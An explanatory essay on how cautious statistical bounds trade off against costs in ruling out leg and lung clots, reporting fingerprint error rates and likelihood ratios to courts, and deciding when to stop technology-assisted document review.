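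With the usual symptom score, both tests missed too many clots. To meet the standard, doctors would have to rely on the tests only in patients with lower scores. They could then spare 23.8% of patients a scan with one test and 12.4% with the other, compared with 35.0% in an earlier study that used the usual score. The upper limit explains only part of this drop, because the two tests were also less reliable.

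In 2017, a subcommittee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis (ISTH) proposed a limit that depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have a clot. Prevalence was falling because doctors had begun to test people with milder symptoms, and lower prevalence makes any strategy look safer. Suppose a strategy misses 2% of clots and clears 60% of the patients without one. If 40% of patients have a clot, 2.17% of those it clears will have one. If only 10% do, the same strategy gives a figure of 0.37%.

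For leg clots, Dronkers, Ende-Verhaar and colleagues (2017), in *Disease prevalence dependent failure rate in diagnostic management studies*, pooled 46 studies with 28,145 patients. They fitted a straight line to the missed-clot rates and took the line's upper 95% confidence limit as the highest acceptable rate. With prevalence x in percent, this limit is

1.25 + 0.026x percent.

| Prevalence | Missed-clot rate of the example strategy | Fitted average of past studies | ISTH limit |
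|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.54% | 1.51% |
| 20% | 0.83% | 0.80% | 1.77% |
| 40% | 2.17% | 1.32% | 2.29% |

The example strategy's missed-clot rate is well below the limit at low prevalence but almost reaches it at 40%, because the rate rises faster with prevalence than the limit does. The line is a rough guide, since prevalence explains only about a fifth of the variation between studies.

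The confidence limit loosens this standard. At 20% prevalence, it allows more than twice the average missed-clot rate of past studies. The caution comes from a second confidence limit, around a new study's own result. *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment*, the protocol for an 18-centre trial, applies the ISTH's limit for lung clots this way. The upper end of the 95% interval for the new strategy's missed-clot rate must stay below 1.85%, regardless of the comparison group's results.

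Meeting such a condition takes a large study. The trial's planners expected a missed-clot rate of 0.5% and calculated that they needed 857 patients. They raised this to 1,234 to allow for similarities among patients at the same hospital and for patients they could not evaluate.

A good strategy can easily fail in a smaller study. Suppose prevalence is 20%, so the limit for leg clots is 1.77%, and a new strategy's true missed-clot rate is 0.8%, the average of past studies. If the study clears 300 patients, a single missed clot puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 1.84%, above the limit. The strategy therefore passes only if it misses no clots, which happens 9% of the time. With 1,000 cleared patients, it can miss up to nine clots and still pass, and it passes 72% of the time.

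### Objections to the clot limit

Both Dronkers and colleagues and *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, a pooled analysis of patient records, stress that the limit is for planning studies, not for treating patients. The pooled analysis leaves doctors to choose an acceptable rate of missed clots for their setting. Among patients referred to hospital by another doctor, strategies that adjusted the D-dimer cut-off to the patient's symptoms missed clots in 2.10% to 3.06% of those they cleared, compared with 0.65% to 0.81% for strategies that adjusted it to the patient's age. In primary care, the symptom-adjusted strategies were as safe as the others and spared more patients a scan.

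A low overall rate can also hide a riskier group. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* reports on a rule that accepts higher D-dimer levels in patients with none of three warning signs. The rule cleared 603 of 748 primary-care patients, and three of them (0.50%) had a clot. The upper limit was 1.57%, which met the 1.85% standard. But all three were among the 134 patients whom the rule cleared despite a D-dimer level above the ordinary cut-off. These were the patients whose treatment the new rule changed, and the evidence of safety was weakest for them, with a rate of 2.24% and an upper limit of 6.90%.

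The same problem appears when researchers estimate each patient's risk separately. PACE-CME's *New diagnostic prediction model with individualized absolute probability score of PE presence* describes a model that estimated the risk of pulmonary embolism at 2% or more for 28% of the patients cleared by one current strategy and 44% of those cleared by another. These figures come from the model's estimates, and nobody has yet tested whether using the model improves care.

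A strict limit can do harm too, because further tests carry risks. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation that uses Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. If the probability of a lung clot is below 1.8%, a D-dimer test does more harm than good, because a positive result leads to a CT scan whose risks outweigh its benefits. The PERC rule is a checklist of eight items, including age, pulse and recent surgery. Among low-risk patients who passed all eight, 1.4% had a clot, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 3%.

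Under the plug-in rule, doctors send these patients home because 1.4% is below 1.8%. If doctors used the upper limit of 3% instead, they would test all of these patients. If 1.4% is right, the extra testing harms patients on average, even though it finds some clots.

Both caution and error can harm patients. Caution leads some patients without a clot to have an unnecessary scan, with its radiation and its chance of a false alarm. If a clot is missed, the patient can suffer lasting damage to the leg, a clot in the lung or death. Before the tests, a patient doesn't know whether she has a clot, so she has reason to care about both kinds of harm.

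### What a jury should hear about fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners compare a partial, often smudged print from a crime scene with a suspect's prints and judge by eye whether they match. For decades, their profession described the method as infallible. In 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

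*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), looked for studies that measured how often examiners declare a match between prints from different people. It found only two with a suitable design. In the first, by FBI scientists and collaborators, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. The Miami-Dade police ran the second. The table leaves out pairs that examiners called inconclusive, as PCAST recommends, because fingerprint evidence against a defendant usually relies on a definite match.

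| Study | False matches among conclusive judgements on prints from different people | Estimated rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST wanted jurors to hear that the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other. It reasoned that courts should worry mainly about underestimating false matches, and that the true rate could reasonably be as high as these upper bounds. Even 1 in 306 would surprise many jurors. In one experiment, mock jurors guessed 1 in 5.5 million.

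PCAST calculated its bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method but accepted three others, which it said give very similar results. The results differ more when a study finds no errors. For no false matches in 100 comparisons, the four upper bounds range from 1.9% to 3.2%, so a jury could hear an upper bound of 1 in 53 or 1 in 31, depending on the method.

The press soon reported the figure of 1 in 18 without the other one. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, called it ridiculous. *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016), a post on a forensic science and law blog, supports his view, arguing that the FBI study was better designed, that many of the Miami-Dade errors looked clerical, and that an upper bound is not an unbiased estimate. It also says that a second examiner would catch many of the mistakes.

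PCAST answers that researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results. Clerical errors also happen in real cases and can do just as much damage. However, removing the 35 apparent clerical errors cuts the estimated error rate to about a sixth of its original value.

The Justice Department proposed multiplying the error rates of two examiners who check the same print. For the FBI study, this would give a combined error rate of about 1 in 365,000. PCAST objected that examiners may make the same mistakes on the same difficult prints. There is little evidence on whether they do. Second examiners in the Miami-Dade study rechecked 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none, which gives a 95% upper bound of 18% on the share they would repeat.

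The blog post also notes that PCAST's bound covers only sampling error, and that applying the studies to real cases is a larger source of uncertainty. The figures support this, since the two studies' estimates differ by a factor of 25, while moving from the estimate to the upper bound doubles the FBI rate and raises the Miami-Dade rate by less than a third. The sampling error may also be larger than the bound implies, because the 3,628 FBI judgements covered only 224 different pairs of non-matching prints and so were not independent.

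Examiners can also leave test items unanswered. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines how unanswered items affect the estimated error rates, an effect that a Clopper–Pearson bound ignores. PCAST's statement to jurors at least shows them that the two studies disagree, which a single upper bound from either study would not show.

### One likelihood ratio or a range?

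Many forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the findings if the suspect is the source divided by their probability if someone else is. Multiplying the odds that the suspect is the source before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the FBI study, examiners correctly matched 92.5% of pairs from the same person. Dividing this by the estimated false-match rate gives a ratio of 559 for a declared match, while dividing it by the upper bound on that rate gives 283.

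The dispute is over which number the expert should give when the data are limited. Suppose a fibre from a crime scene matches the suspect's coat, as any fibre from that coat certainly would. A reference collection shows how common the fibre is in other coats. The table gives the likelihood ratio for a small and a large collection.

| Coats with the same fibre | Ratio from observed frequency | Ratio from posterior mean, uniform prior | Ratio from 95% upper bound on frequency |
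|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | 200 | 101 | 43 |
| 197 of 20,000 | 102 | 101 | 90 |

In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* (2016), Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argued that an expert should give the court a single value for the likelihood ratio, because putting an interval around it misunderstands what a probability is. The ratio's denominator is the expert's probability that another source would show the same features, and they argued in *Rejoinder* (2016) that this probability already expresses the expert's uncertainty. An expert who began with a uniform prior would report 101 in both rows, for the same reason that a posterior mean is enough for a single decision.

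In *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), Marjan Sjerps and colleagues agree that the likelihood ratio is the best way to evaluate forensic evidence, but reject the view that it makes no sense to ask how uncertain the ratio is. A court told only that the ratio is 101 can't tell whether the expert looked at 200 coats or 20,000. With 200, a few more coats could change the ratio considerably. A defence lawyer who knew this might ask for a larger collection of coats before the trial.

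Forensic software also produces different ratios when it is trained on different data, which some researchers take as a sign that the ratio is imprecise. Biedermann (2016) replies that a probability completely describes what someone knows at a given time, and that new data require a new probability. This is a good answer to how much a juror should change her mind now, but it doesn't address the defence lawyer's question of whether to collect more data first.

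Critics of the single value also object that the theory behind it concerns one person's own beliefs and decisions, whereas in a trial the expert chooses the prior and the jury has to use the result. Biedermann, Bozza and Aitken (2017), in *The meaning of justified subjectivism*, tried to reconcile the two sides by explaining that a personal probability still needs a justification. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) defends a strict division of labour in which experts supply the likelihood ratio and the court supplies the prior odds. The court can question the expert about the data under this arrangement, so the defence could still learn that the collection held only 200 coats.

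The forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison has argued for a cautious adjustment that moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 when data are scarce, which protects defendants from overstated matches. If the odds of guilt were even before the fibre evidence, a ratio of 101 raises the probability of guilt to 99.0%, while a ratio of 43 raises it only to 97.7%.

However, moving a ratio towards 1 also weakens evidence of innocence. A finding that is 101 times more probable if someone else is the source might be treated as only 43 times more probable. The adjustment compounds, as cautious risk estimates do. Three independent findings with ratios of 101 give a combined ratio of about a million, while three with ratios of 43 give about 80,000. A legal system that wants to protect innocent defendants can instead require a higher probability of guilt for conviction, without altering the evidence.

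Overstated matches harm innocent defendants, but caution that leads a court to acquit a guilty person harms victims and the public. Examiners already prefer to miss a match than to declare a false one. In a palm-print study described in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, they wrongly declared a match at a rate of 0.7% and wrongly ruled one out at a rate of 9.5%. Using an upper bound on false matches adds to the caution examiners have already applied.

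### When to stop reading documents

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read from the top, and the software learns from their decisions as they go. The lawyers want to stop once they have found a target share of the relevant documents, often 80%. The share found so far is called recall, and nobody can know it exactly without reading everything.

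A common rule of thumb in document review is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that this frequently misses a 95% recall target. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) explains that such rules also give reviewers no information about the recall they have reached.

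*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) compares rules that use a random sample instead. Before the main review, separate reviewers label randomly chosen documents. Suppose 50 are relevant. As the main review proceeds, the lawyers count how many of those 50 they have found.

The point-estimate rule, which Lewis and colleagues call PET, stops the review as soon as estimated recall meets the target. With a target of 80%, that means finding 40 of the 50. The lower-bound rule, QBCB, requires 45, the smallest count for which the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound reaches 80%.

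The binomial distribution gives both the number of documents found when each rule stops and the chance that recall is still below 80% at that point. The average recall is the number found divided by one more than the number of relevant documents in the sample.

| Relevant documents in the sample | PET stops after finding | Chance that PET falls short | QBCB stops after finding | Average recall with QBCB |
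|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 45% | 14 | 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 58% | 45 | 88% |
| 457 | 366 | 51% | 380 | 83% |

QBCB falls short at most 5% of the time in every row. PET falls short about half the time regardless of sample size, although the shortfalls are smaller with larger samples.

PET can also miss the target on average. With 50 relevant documents in the sample, its average recall is 40/51, or 78.4%. Review stops when the 40th of these is found, and on average that document lies 40/51 of the way through all the relevant documents, not 40/50. Lewis and colleagues attribute the bias to checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping the first time it passes.

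They also propose a corrected point-estimate rule, QPET, which never requires more than one extra sample document. Here it stops at 41, raising average recall to 80.4%. But it still falls short 44% of the time, too often for a lawyer who has promised a court 80% in a particular case.

### Paying for the lower bound

Going from 40 to 45 of the 50 sample documents raises average recall by about ten percentage points, but the lawyers have to read further down the ranking. Relevant documents become rarer there, so each additional point of recall requires reading more documents than the last. Lewis and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating extra recall as a bonus. A company that must hand over 80% of the relevant documents does not benefit if its lawyers give the other side 90%.

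A larger sample means reading more documents at first but can reduce the total, because the rule can then stop the review closer to 80%. If the sample contains 14 relevant documents, the smallest number that works, the review has to find all 14. Lewis and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 161,000 news stories, drawing 100 samples of each size. For one topic, which made up 3% of the collection, the worst sample with 14 relevant documents led to reading 152,324 documents in total, nearly the whole collection.

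The worst-case total for that topic was lowest when the sample contained 129 relevant documents. If 3% of documents are relevant, finding 129 takes a random sample of about 4,300 documents, compared with about 470 to find 14. For another topic, using 30 relevant documents instead of 14 reduced the worst-case total by a factor of 14.

The smallest sample required the least total review effort for stories about Algeria, because random sampling found only about one relevant story per 410 documents. The main review also found all of these stories within its first 6,400 documents, so stopping earlier would have saved little.

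A slightly larger sample can mean more reviewing. With 21 relevant documents in the sample, reviewers still have to find all of them, which is harder than finding all of 14. With 22 they can miss one, and for most topics this took less reviewing than using either 14 or 21. Requiring reviewers to find every sample document also makes the rule sensitive to labeling errors. If one irrelevant document is wrongly labeled relevant, the main review may have to continue almost to the end before reaching it.

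*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) estimates recall from a statistical model of the review, which avoids the work of reviewing a separate random sample. Among the rules tested, the more cautious version, which allowed for the estimate's standard deviation, came closest to its recall targets as measured by average squared error, though it doesn't guarantee meeting them.

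Recall may be the wrong quantity to bound. Medical researchers use the same software to find studies for systematic reviews, which combine all the evidence on a question, such as a diagnostic test's accuracy. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping the search once the review meets the reader's need for information, whatever share of the studies it has found. In tests on real reviews of diagnostic accuracy, this was more efficient than existing rules, most of which target a level of recall.

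In a lawsuit, the side searching for documents pays its lawyers for more hours if it searches more cautiously. If it stops too early, the other side may never see documents that would have helped its case, and has no easy way to find out. Courts can make the searching side bear some of the consequences by punishing it for missing its stated target, as has happened in the United States. In a systematic review, the researchers do the extra reading, while a missed study can harm patients whose doctors rely on the review.
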